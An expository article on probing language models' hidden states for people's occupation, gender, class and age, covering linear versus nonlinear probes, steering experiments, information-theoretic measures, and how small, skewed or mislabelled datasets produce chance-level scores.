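MRR can also be high for a probe that ignores the person. If half the people are men and half are women, a probe that always ranks "male" first and "female" second scores 0.75. Averages over all seven relations are therefore hard to interpret. Names are probably a much weaker clue to occupation than to gender, language or religion, so an occupation score well above the majority baseline would be better evidence of stored facts than the same margin for gender.

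### A user's job as a clue to gender and class

The next experiments concern users, about whom the model has no stored facts. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for a user's gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), but not for occupation or age. They used occupation as a clue from which the model might infer the other traits.

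The training set consisted of 2,500 first-person messages in which the user states all three traits. A quarter of all the study's prompts were translated into ten other languages. Each training message also mentions someone with different traits, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A classifier that only checks which words are present can't solve that example, because both "poor" and "rich" appear and it would need to know which one goes with "I'm". The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token, one for each trait and layer.

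The scores are areas under the curve (AUC). For gender, AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so random guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored above 0.9 on all four models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tried an MLP probe on OLMo2-1B, which had the lowest score, and found no significant improvement.

High scores on stated traits are not surprising, because the message contains the answer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a more informative test using messages that state only the user's job, such as nanny. They wrote 25 messages for each of 50 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, applied their existing probes without further training, and compared the results with labour statistics. If a model associates nannies with women, the gender probe should score the nanny's messages as female.

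The table gives the AUC on stated traits, followed by two rank correlations for the job messages. A rank correlation of 1 means the probe ranks the occupations in the same order as the statistics do, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti plot OLMo's results for these comparisons but don't give correlations.

| Model | Layer | AUC, stated traits | Gender score and share of women in the job | Class score and hourly wage |
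|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 20 of 40 | 0.995 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 of 40 | 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13 of 24 | 0.990 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| OLMo2-1B | 13 of 16 | 0.921 | – | – |

The gender scores follow the statistics closely in all three models with a reported correlation. The class scores follow them much less closely, except in GPT-OSS. Qwen's correlation for class is 0.40, which means that wage rank accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in the rank of its class scores. The probe may have failed to recover class, or Qwen may associate jobs with a social standing that differs from their pay, as it might for a poorly paid curate or a well-paid plumber.

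OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look for the source of its associations. They sampled a thousand snippets of text for each occupation and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing the job. The share of women in each occupation's snippets correlated at 0.80 with OLMo's gender scores.

The successful transfer from stated traits to jobs rules out the simplest text-only explanation, that the probe only detects words it saw in training. A classifier trained to count words in the original messages would have learned weights for "woman" and "man" but none for "nanny", so it couldn't use that word. The transfer doesn't rule out an explanation based on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that Kozlowski and colleagues had already found dimensions of gender, race and class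 in such embeddings. A probe trained on static vectors for "woman" and "man" might therefore also classify "nanny" correctly. Comparing it with the hidden-state probes would show how much the language model adds, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report neither this kind of baseline nor a control task.

Their probes also could not identify the user's job, because two jobs with similar pay and a similar share of women could get nearly the same scores for gender and class. The experiment recovers something closer to the "occupation gender" relation than to a person's occupation.

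### Changing the user's apparent traits

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the models use these directions. During text generation they changed the hidden state at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the direction that the probe found for a trait, and α sets how far the hidden state moves along it. A negative α moves the hidden state the other way. The researchers then asked the model to guess something about the user that depends on the trait, and collected 100 answers at each value of α.

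For gender, the question was whether the user's first name was Luna or Max. For class, it was whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan, and for race, whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As α increased, the answers shifted from one option to the other. This shift is evidence for the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, at least for these traits and questions. The evidence does not extend to occupation, because no experiment moved the hidden state along an occupation direction.

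### The age of a user in four groups

Probes for user age have also scored well. An informal experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, used 600 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written to imitate four kinds of user: children, adolescents, adults and older adults. The experimenter added the words "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, which makes the model more likely to represent age at the last token. The experimenter then trained a logistic regression for each age group on that token's hidden state at each of the 28 layers. Accuracy rose towards the middle layers and stayed high in the later ones, with some probes reaching 95 percent. If the four groups were equal in size, guessing would get 25 percent.

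The labels in this experiment are the ages GPT-3.5 was told to imitate, not the ages of real people, and its imitations rely on stereotypes. A message about dinosaurs and candy activated the direction for children, and one about retirement activated the direction for older adults. Further tests confirmed that the age-related nouns were responsible. A classifier that only counted words could use the same nouns, so without a text-only baseline it is hard to tell whether 95 percent accuracy reflects the model's inference about the user or just the topic of the conversation.

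Steering gives some evidence that the directions affect the model's output. Adding the direction for an age group at layer 20 produced replies that seemed to suit that group, although only the experimenter judged them. When asked which age group the user belonged to, the model answered "child" for most conversations, whatever the right answer was. Adding the direction for the correct group made these answers more accurate, and subtracting it made the model worse at reporting the group with a code word.

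Here a linear probe recovered the age group, but the model mostly failed to state it. The mismatch for chief executives was the reverse, since GPT-J could give answers that linear methods couldn't reproduce. The steering result doesn't show that the model could have used the age information unaided, because the experimenter had to know the right group to choose the direction.

### The age of real authors in older models

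*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested a harder version of the task. Its probes predicted whether product reviews were written by someone under 35 or over 45, using reviews by real people who had given their age on Trustpilot. Leaving out everyone in between reduced errors from unclear boundaries, but it also made the task easier than predicting age in general. The younger group wrote 52 percent of the 5,269 reviews, so always guessing "under 35" would be right only slightly more than half the time.

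The language models were versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which fill in missing words rather than continue a text. Lauscher and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each review and fed the average to a small nonlinear network.

Because a nonlinear probe may learn much of the task by itself, they also measured minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If two age labels are equally common and the hidden states give no useful information about them, sending the labels for 5,000 reviews takes 5,000 bits, one per label. If a probe can predict the labels from the hidden states, the sender only has to correct its errors, which takes fewer bits.

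In practice, the researchers divide the data into slices that grow from 0.1 percent of the data to all of it. They train a probe on one slice, measure its loss on the next, and add up the losses:

codelength = t₁ + L₂ + L₃ + … + L₁₁

The term t₁ is the number of labels in the first slice, which take one bit each to encode because no probe has been trained yet. Each later term is the total loss, in bits, on one slice. If a probe succeeds only after many examples, its early mistakes add to the codelength, so a short codelength means that the information is easy to extract. MDL and ordinary probing gave similar trends across the models.

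Neither measure separates an author's age from the topic of the review. If younger people review different products than older people do, a probe can predict age from the product names. Lauscher and colleagues use the detection of ungrammatical sentences as what they call a control task, which shows how well the same models encode a simpler property of language. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels.

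Lauscher and colleagues concluded that the models encode age and gender, but that doing so remained a major challenge. Their probes' performance on gender depended heavily on the kind of text. With the same type of probe, F1 for RoBERTa-large was 0.81 on Facebook posts by public figures and 0.57 on posts by members of Congress. The researchers suggested that formal writing contains fewer signs of the author's gender.

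Training the language model on more text improved results. Lauscher and colleagues compared RoBERTa-type models trained on between one million and about 30 billion words. The last step, from one billion to 30 billion, raised F1 by an average of 8.6 points across their datasets, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Current models are trained on far more text, which is one reason to expect better results for age today.

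But the probing experiments have changed along with the models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote messages that contain a stated trait or a single clear clue, and the conversations in the Llama experiment came from a model told to sound like someone of a certain age. A Trustpilot review may contain no clue to its author's age. The best possible score on the reviews depends on what the reviewers wrote, so the high scores on newer models don't show how well a probe would do on them.

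## Results in which linear and nonlinear probes both fail

No published study seems to report a linear and a nonlinear probe both scoring at chance on people's occupations and ages. The closest cases involve either a linear probe alone or a different attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues' linear probes beat the majority baseline on occupation in five models, so a joint failure on occupation would be specific to the model, layer and data tested. Still, researchers often run an MLP probe after a linear one fails, and they need to know what they can conclude if it fails too.

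### What each combination of scores supports

A wide enough MLP probe can copy any linear probe. For any weighted sum w·h:

w·h = ReLU(w·h) − ReLU(−w·h)

If w·h is −3, the right-hand side is 0 − 3. Leaving constants aside, two hidden units per occupation are therefore enough for an MLP to give exactly the same scores as a linear probe. The best possible MLP probe is at least as good as the best possible linear one, which leaves three patterns:

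| Linear probe | MLP probe | What the pattern supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The attribute is linearly decodable at this layer and token | Whether the model uses it, and whether clues in the text explain the scores |
| At chance | Succeeds | The hidden state carries information that this linear probe did not read | Whether the model represents the attribute or the MLP works it out from other features |
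| At chance | At chance | These probes found nothing with these training examples | Whether the information is absent, is somewhere else in the network, or needs more data or a different probe |

When only the MLP succeeds, the model may use a nonlinear code. Small artificial networks can contain such codes, as in a puzzle described in *One axis and two features*. However, the forum post *Linear vs non-linear probes for interpretability* argues that the MLP may just be computing the attribute from features that the model represents separately. In the Othello models, the MLP's advantage came mostly from labelling the discs as black and white instead of "mine" and "yours".

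When a linear probe and an MLP both score at chance, the result is weaker evidence for a nonlinear code than the linear probe's failure alone, because an MLP could read many such codes. Positive evidence for a nonlinear code requires finding one, as researchers did with the circle that represents days of the week. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles and spirals as nonlinear representations, and separately lists the link between companies and chief executives under "representation not found".

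### MLP probes that miss a readable signal

Published scores come from trained probes, which can perform far worse than the best possible ones. An MLP may therefore score lower than a linear probe, even though it can compute the same function.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes for detecting hallucinations in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two languages. Across 18 combinations of model, language and token position, the MLP had the higher AUC in ten, but never by more than 0.03. Its worst result was for Mistral on Hinglish, where its AUC was 0.70 and the linear probe's was 0.89, so using only the MLP would have badly underestimated how much information about hallucination the hidden states contained.

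MLP probes can also learn a shortcut that disappears in the test data. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge. In a test with decoy answers in the text, the MLP's accuracy fell to about 54 percent, close to chance, while the linear probe's stayed well above chance. The paper attributes the MLP's drop to its reliance on repeated names.

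Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that an MLP did much better than a linear probe in one experiment and much worse in another, both on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. They used the model's hidden states before it had written anything to predict whether it would solve a maths problem. A problem counted as solved if the most common of five answers was right. As effort went from low to high, the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The MLP reached 0.76 at high effort, recovering most of the loss. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the signal was still there but harder to separate linearly.

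At medium effort, however, the MLP scored 0.67 and the linear probe 0.70, so the MLP's advantage did not grow steadily with effort. The high-effort score also depends on few failures, since the model solved 92 percent of the problems. Changing the label and dataset reversed which probe did better at high effort. In the other experiment, on problems from American school competitions, the probes predicted what share of the five answers would be right. The linear probe's high-effort predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true shares, compared with 0.11 for the MLP's.

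Given these results, it is risky to treat an MLP as a conclusive test when a linear probe fails. With a few hundred people in the training set, the MLP may fail because it has too many weights to fit, even when the hidden states contain information about occupation or age.

### Information in a hidden state and information a probe can use

Even when both probes fail, the hidden state for a named person almost always contains information about that person's occupation, in the technical sense of "information".

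Mutual information, I(Y; H), is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state H reduces uncertainty about the label Y. The model computes H from its input text X, and no computation on X can add information about Y that X didn't already have. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that different sentences always give different hidden states. The sentence could then in principle be recovered from the hidden states, so no information about the property is lost. The paper concludes that probing may not be well-grounded, and that researchers who do it should use the best probe available instead of deliberately restricting it.

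If everyone in a dataset has a different name and a known job, the name determines the job. The string "Miles Davis" therefore contains all the information about his occupation, and so does the vector that a network with random weights computes from it. To extract the job from that vector, a probe would need a lookup table of names and jobs. Mutual information is thus the same for a model that has learned that Davis was a musician and one that encodes only his name.

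One answer is to count only the information that a particular family of probes can use. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed this measure in 2020 and called it V-information, where V is the family, such as all linear probes:

V-information = L₀ − L(V)

L₀ is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a prediction can achieve without the hidden state, and L(V) is the lowest that any probe in the family achieves with it. In the earlier example of 55 athletes, 20 politicians, 15 musicians and 10 actors, the best prediction without the hidden state assigns each job a probability equal to its share and has a loss of 1.68 bits. If the best linear probe has a loss of 1.10 bits, the hidden state contains 0.58 bits of linearly usable information.

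Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase as the model processes its input. A linear probe can extract very little about a politician's occupation from the letters of their name, but it might extract a lot from a middle-layer hidden state. V-information can therefore reflect that the model has made a person's occupation easier to read.

V-information also explains why a probe's success is more informative than its failure. L(V) is the loss of the best probe in the family, so the probe a researcher trains can't have a lower loss, apart from sampling error in the test. The usable information calculated from the trained probe's loss is therefore a lower bound. For example, a loss of 1.10 bits shows that at least 0.58 bits are usable. If a linear probe and an MLP both perform at chance, the bound is zero, which holds for any representation because usable information can't be negative.

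*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes the amount of training data in its definition of information. It measures how much an observer with certain prior beliefs and a limited number of examples can learn about the label from the hidden state. Like V-information, this quantity can increase with processing. It also reflects how easy the information is to extract, as does the description length in the experiments of Lauscher and colleagues. On this view, if both probes fail with 700 people in the training set, the result shows only that these probes could not learn to read occupation from 700 examples.

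### Texts that contain no clue

Linear and nonlinear probes may both fail for strangers because the text doesn't indicate their occupation or age. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate how much this missing information can limit a probe for a demographic trait such as gender.

They assume that only a share α of texts contains a clue. The hidden states of these texts form two clusters, one per class, with s as the distance between the clusters relative to their spread. The other texts fall in a third cluster halfway between, whichever class the writer belongs to. AUC compares random pairs of texts, one from each class. Both texts in a pair contain a clue with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1−α), and neither does with probability (1−α)². In the last case the probe can only guess. The highest possible AUC is therefore

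AUC = α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability of ranking the pair correctly.

Suppose the clusters are so far apart that any text with a clue is easy to classify. Both Φ terms are then 1, and the formula simplifies to 1 − (1−α)²/2. No probe can get an AUC above 0.76 if three texts in ten contain a clue, or above 0.60 if one in ten does. When the clusters are closer together, at s = 2, these limits fall to 0.65 and 0.55.

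These limits apply to every classifier, so switching to an MLP doesn't help. Hai and Li report that nonlinear probes, including MLPs, were subject to the same limit in their experiments. They also tested the formula on six open models and four kinds of social bias. When every text contained an explicit marker, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", AUC was close to 1. They used the separation of the clusters in these easy cases to predict how AUC would fall as they mixed in neutral texts, without adjusting the formula to fit the later scores.

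The formula assumes that texts without a marker contain no information about the writer. Real texts may still contain weak hints, such as a stereotypically male or female occupation, and Hai and Li measured this leakage instead of assuming there was none. But the formula is still a fair guide for a collection of product reviews in which one in ten reveals the writer's age. Linear and nonlinear probes would both score a little above chance on any language model, and a small test set could easily fail to detect even that difference. The failure would be evidence about the reviews, not about how the model encodes age.

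### The profession probe on Pythia-70M

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset and hidden states from Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. Their logistic regression on the final layer did no better than chance, and they could not identify why. When they switched to the previous layer, a probe trained on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses reached 93 percent accuracy on balanced data, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

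*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports the same problem with the same model and task. The input to its probes was the average of the hidden states over all the tokens in a biography. The probes were trained for only one pass through the data, with a fixed learning rate of 0.01.

Both works report only linear probes, so it is unknown whether an MLP would also have failed on the final layer. But both also describe results from the final layer as only slightly worse than those from the layer before. A result slightly below 93 percent is far above chance, so the failure looks more like a training problem than a missing attribute, and the outcome probably depended on how the probe was trained. A single pass through the data may not bring a logistic regression close to its best weights, especially if some coordinates of the hidden state are much larger than others. Rescaling the coordinates and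 training until the loss stops falling would test the final layer better than adding hidden units.

Losing all information about profession in the final layer would also be surprising, because each layer only adds to the hidden state. The final layer would have to cancel the signal the probe had used in earlier layers, or add enough to obscure it. This is possible, but a chance-level score from a briefly trained probe is weak evidence that it happened.

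Marks and colleagues also show how much a probe's results depend on its training examples, even when the layer stays the same. In their main experiment, they trained a probe on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On balanced data, the probe got only 62 percent of professions right, while its answers matched the person's gender 87 percent of the time. For one of the four combinations of job and gender, its accuracy on profession was 24 percent. The probe had mostly learned gender, which fitted its training labels perfectly. An MLP trained on the same biographies could easily have failed in the same way, since gender would have fitted its labels as well as profession did. Both probes would then have failed at a layer from which profession can be decoded with 93 percent accuracy.

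### Spatial relations in CLIP

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested linear and nonlinear probes on the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Both kinds of probe nearly failed to recover spatial relations such as "inside" or "behind".

In one study, researchers generated captions from annotated images and trained probes to identify one relation in each caption from the hidden state at its end. They then changed the relation, turning "A light is outside a shop" into "A light is inside a shop", and checked whether the probe predicted the new one. With 16 relations, chance is about 6 percent. At the last layer, the linear probe was right 13 percent of the time and the MLP 15 percent. The linear score, on 242 test captions, was still significantly above chance. But a linear classifier given only the caption's word counts was right 42 percent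 of the time, so the encoder had made the relation much harder to recover than it was from the input.

Garg and Shani conclude that the relation is lost from the end of the caption, not hidden there in a nonlinear form. Here, "lost" means that these probes can no longer use the information. The comparison across layers supports their conclusion. At the encoder's second layer, the MLP was right 28 percent of the time and the linear probe only 11 percent, so the MLP could learn something about spatial relations from fewer than 1,200 training captions when the hidden state made it accessible. That advantage had disappeared by layer 10. The MLP may still have been hard to train, because it had about 166,000 weights and did worse than a linear classifier when both were given word counts, at 28 percent against 42 percent.

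A linear probe could still read the relation at the tokens of the relation word itself, where it was right about 99 percent of the time. This only shows that the vector at "inside" still identifies the word "inside", but it means the encoder had not discarded the relation everywhere. Some of the loss at the end of the caption came from compressing up to five sentences into one vector. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, accuracy at the end of the caption rose to 55 percent.

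Linear and nonlinear probes could similarly both fail on occupation. If a long biography uses the word "nurse" once, the hidden state at that word may reveal the job even if neither probe can recover it from the hidden state at the final token.

### Asking the model and probing another attribute

A joint failure is easier to interpret if researchers also ask the model for the attribute directly. For stored facts, a good prompt format is the one Rohweder and colleagues use, which lists eight examples of the relation, one per line, followed by the new person's name. If the model gives the right job for most people, it can produce the information, so the probes must have failed because of where they were applied, how the model encodes the information, or the probes themselves. If the model does no better than always guessing the most common job, the simplest explanation is that it never learned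 these people's jobs. When the results are mixed, researchers can repeat the probing with only the people whose jobs the model gets right.

The question has to be direct because free writing is a poor test of what a model has learned. Rohweder and colleagues had OLMo-3-7B write about each subject after openings such as "[name] is best known for". The text included the correct occupation for only 25 percent of people and the capital for only 29 percent of countries. A model can leave Paris out of a description of France even if it has learned that Paris is the capital.

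A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the hidden state the probe read contained the information, since the model may retrieve it later. Similarly, CLIP picked the caption with the right relation 69 percent of the time in a two-way choice, even though neither probe could read much about relations from its final vector. In the Llama experiment on user age, the model kept answering "child" even though linear probes identified the age group, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the information was absent either.

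The other check is to predict a different attribute of the same people, using the same hidden states, split and training settings. If the probes recover people's countries of birth but not their occupations, at least the code works and the chosen token contains some information about the person. If every result is at chance, the pipeline is the first thing to check. Garg and Shani's comparison attribute was colour. At the same layer and position where the probes nearly failed on spatial relations, the linear probe identified the new colour 38 percent of the time and the MLP 40 percent, compared with 8 percent by chance. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the colour probes had about 1,900 training captions. For Pythia-70M, gender would be a natural choice, because the biographies have labels for both gender and profession. If a final-layer probe failed on gender too, that would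 be strong evidence of faulty training.

The control attribute should be about as difficult to recover as the one on which the probes failed. Gender is therefore a poor control for occupation when the input is a name. A much better control would have a similar number of classes to occupation, a similar number of people in each, and little connection to the spelling of names.

The checks are most useful together. If the model doesn't know people's jobs but the probes recover a comparable control attribute, the probes probably fail on occupation because the model didn't learn it. If the model answers questions about jobs correctly but the probes also fail on the control attribute, the problem is probably in the pipeline. If the model answers correctly and both probes recover the control attribute but score at chance on occupation, the next step is to try other layers, other tokens and a larger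 training set before looking for an unusual encoding.

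## How small, skewed and mislabelled datasets produce chance-level scores

Many of the datasets used in published results on linear encodings are small. Of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected, 21 have fewer than 50 examples, including "occupation age", which pairs 45 jobs with the age people associate with them. With so few examples, a probe can score at chance even when the hidden states encode the attribute well, or beat chance by luck without having learned anything. Faulty labels can also raise or lower the score.

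### The test set for "occupation age"

GPT-J gives the right answer for about 26 of the 45 jobs. This count seems to leave out the eight jobs that Hernandez and colleagues use to calculate the LRE, so the test set for "occupation age" has about 26 jobs. In every trial, the count is exactly eight below the number of examples for both capital cities (16 of 24) and presidents' birth years (11 of 19).

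Suppose that half of these jobs have the label "old" and half "young". The probability that a guessing probe gets exactly k of them right is

P(k) = C(26, k) / 2²⁶

where C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k jobs from 26. Adding up these probabilities shows that guessing gets between 8 and 18 jobs right in 97 percent of runs, which means a score anywhere from 31 to 69 percent. It gets at least 17 right with probability 0.08 and at least 18 with probability 0.04. The LRE's faithfulness of 0.68 corresponds to an average of 17.5 right answers, so it is right at the edge of what luck can produce.

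Hernandez and colleagues report that the score varied by only 0.03 across 24 trials, but this doesn't make it more reliable, because all the trials drew on the same 45 jobs. The variation shows how much the score depends on which eight examples are chosen, not how much it would change with 45 different jobs. For 26 independently chosen jobs, the sampling error is about nine percentage points.

Testing only the jobs that GPT-J gets right can also unbalance the classes. Suppose that 18 of the 37 remaining jobs are old and 19 are young, and that GPT-J leans towards "old". It might get 17 of the old jobs right but only 9 of the young ones. Always answering "old" would then score 65 percent on the 26 jobs in the test set, even though the original 37 were almost evenly split. Hernandez and colleagues don't state the class balance, so we can't tell how close this example is to their test set.

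Small test sets can also hide a real signal. The table shows how many correct answers a probe needs to score significantly above chance (one-sided p < 0.05) when two classes are equally common. The last two columns show how often a probe would get at least that many if its true accuracy were 60 or 70 percent.

| Test examples | Right answers needed | Success rate at 60% true accuracy | Success rate at 70% true accuracy |
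|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 7% | 20% |
| 26 | 18 | 23% | 63% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 99% |
| 200 | 113 | 86% | over 99% |

If a researcher set aside a fifth of the 45 jobs for testing, a trained probe would be tested on only nine. Even if the probe's true accuracy were 70 percent, its score would then look like chance in four experiments out of five.

Luck is easier to rule out when there are more classes. If 31 occupations were equally common, random guessing would get fewer than one of 26 people right on average, and the chance of getting five or more right would be below 1 in 500. But occupations are rarely so evenly spread, and if 30 percent of the people were actors, always answering "actor" would get about eight right.

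Researchers can estimate the necessary test size before they run a full experiment. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that uses a small pilot study to estimate how many more examples would be enough to tell two probing set-ups apart.

### Training accuracy and Cover's theorem

Perfect accuracy on the training jobs would not be evidence that GPT-J encodes the ages people associate with them. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. To fit 36 training jobs, a linear probe needs weights w for which

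w·hᵢ = yᵢ  for i = 1, …, 36

where yᵢ is +1 for an old job and −1 for a young one. This is a set of 36 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless one of the hidden states happens to be a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any labels. If H is the matrix whose rows are the 36 hidden states, one solution is

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

There are about 69 billion ways to label 36 jobs as old or young, and for each, some linear probe classifies all 36 correctly.

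In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labelings a flat boundary can produce in general. For N points with d coordinates each, and a probe with a constant term, the number is

2 Σ C(N−1, k), summed from k = 0 to k = d

as long as the points have no accidental alignments, such as three on one line. In a plane, a straight line can produce all eight labelings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labelings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the line fails when opposite corners share a label.

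The formula implies that a linear probe can fit every possible labeling when N is at most d + 1, and exactly half of them when N is twice d + 1. On GPT-J, a linear probe can therefore fit any labels for up to 4,097 subjects, and half of all possible labelings for 8,194. Every relation in the 2023 dataset has fewer than 1,000 subjects. An MLP probe wide enough to copy a linear one can fit all of these labelings too.

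Training accuracy is more informative when the probe has few input coordinates. Cover's formula shows that a linear probe on hidden states compressed to ten coordinates can fit less than 1 percent of the possible labelings of 36 jobs. However, the compression may discard information about the attribute.

### A good encoding and too few training examples

A probe can fit all its training examples and still do little better than chance on new ones, even when the attribute has a clear linear encoding. Suppose the hidden states for old and young jobs form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the d coordinates. A probe that used the true direction μ would have an accuracy of Φ(m), where m is the length of μ and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 2, its accuracy would be 98 percent.

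A real probe has to estimate μ from n training examples. A simple way is to flip the sign of the hidden states for young jobs and average all of them. Random variation adds an error to this average, and the squared length of the error is about d/n. The accuracy on new jobs is then roughly

Φ(m² / √(m² + d/n))

With 4,096 coordinates, this comes to 64 percent for 36 training jobs and 90 percent for 700 training examples. The encoding is equally good in both cases, but a researcher with 36 training jobs and nine test jobs would probably report a chance-level score.

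The example exaggerates the problem for most real models, because their hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the effective number of coordinates. To check whether a failed probe needed more data, a researcher can train it on increasingly large portions of the training set. If accuracy is still rising when the probe is trained on the full set, its low score is weak evidence that the representations don't encode occupation or age.

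In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on 113 yes-or-no tasks, one of which was to tell whether a historical figure was a politician. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and used at least 100 test examples for every task. They wanted to test whether sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands, help when data is scarce. If a single feature stood for "politician", a probe might need only a handful of examples to find it. But adding probes on these features to a set of ordinary methods, including logistic regression and MLPs, did not meaningfully improve results at any training size, or when they made one class much rarer than the other.

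With very small datasets, researchers often use leave-one-out testing, in which they train on all the examples but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for every example. This makes good use of the data but can produce scores far below chance. For example, a dataset might have 46 jobs, 23 old and 23 young, and hidden states that contain no useful information. When an old job is left out, the training set has 22 old jobs and 23 young ones, so a probe that defaults to the more common label wrongly predicts "young". The reverse happens for every young job, so the probe scores zero. Leaving out one job of each class at a time keeps the training set balanced and avoids the problem.

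### Relations dominated by one answer

Rohweder and colleagues took 100 people from the native-language relation, and 69 of them were French speakers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* excludes the relation that pairs landmarks with continents because 74 percent of its answers are Antarctica.

Such skew raises raw scores and makes the majority baseline harder to beat. The LRE's faithfulness in GPT-J is 0.65 for native languages and 0.56 for continents. If the test examples are as skewed as the figures above, neither score beats always answering "French" or "Antarctica", though both are well above the 3 and 20 percent expected from picking at random among the 30 languages or five continents. OLMo-3-7B scores 0.92 on both relations, which would beat both majority baselines.

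The skew also changes what a probe learns. If 74 percent of the training landmarks are in Antarctica, a well-calibrated probe should answer "Antarctica" unless the evidence in the hidden state favours another continent by almost three to one. With a weak signal the evidence is rarely that strong, so the probe gives the same answer almost every time and its accuracy matches the baseline. The signal may still show in the probe's probabilities. For example, the probability it assigns to Antarctica could be consistently a little lower for landmarks in Europe. Accuracy doesn't reflect such differences, but AUC does because it depends only on how the probe ranks the examples.

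Another check is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Suppose a probe has to tell French speakers from everyone else, and gets all 69 French speakers right but only 6 of the other 31 people. Its accuracy is 75 percent against a baseline of 69, while its balanced accuracy is 60 percent against a baseline of 50. Balanced accuracy is noisier, though, because half of it depends on only 31 people.

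Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, compared trained linear maps with the majority baseline on all 47 relations. They trained one compact network to generate the maps for all relations at once, rather than fitting each relation separately. On examples outside the training set, the maps matched or beat the baseline for 34 relations and fell below it for the other 13. On an extended set of 79 relations, average accuracy was 0.42 and the baseline 0.30, yet 22 relations were still below their baselines. A map that scores 0.5 on a relation with a baseline of 0.6 has clearly picked up something other than the most common answer, but it is still less accurate than always guessing that answer. Many of these relations have only a few dozen examples, so a score below the baseline may also reflect poor training more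 than the model's encoding.

### Wrong labels

Random errors in the test labels pull every score towards chance. If a share η of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong, a probe with a true accuracy of a scores

½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2η)

If one label in five is wrong, a probe that is actually right 95 percent of the time scores 77 percent, and if half the labels are wrong, every probe scores 50 percent.

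Errors in the training labels also make the probe itself worse. In the example with two clusters, they shrink the estimate of μ by a factor of 1 − 2η, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of training examples by (1 − 2η)². If one label in five is wrong, 700 examples train the probe about as well as 250 correctly labelled ones.

Labels for chatbot users often come from what the users report about themselves, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite users who respond randomly as a realistic source of errors. In their experiments, they flipped up to half of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. They also stopped using validation scores to choose between types of probe, because the validation labels were corrupted too. A researcher who chooses a layer by its score on mislabelled data may likewise choose the wrong one.

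A researcher can estimate η, the share of labels that are wrong, by checking a random sample of labels against a second source. Even a perfect probe could score no higher than 1 − η.

### Names that bring to mind someone else

A label can be correct for the person in the dataset but wrong for the person or thing the model associates with the name. The occupation relation lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor. When Rohweder and colleagues examined which tokens OLMo was ready to output about him, the top one was "whistlebl". They suggest that the model was representing Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For another actor, Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

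Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition. They conclude that the last few tokens of a name tend to determine which entity the model represents, so "Rolf" isn't enough to identify the actor. The problem also affects names of things other than people. The star name "rho01 Cnc" led to "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

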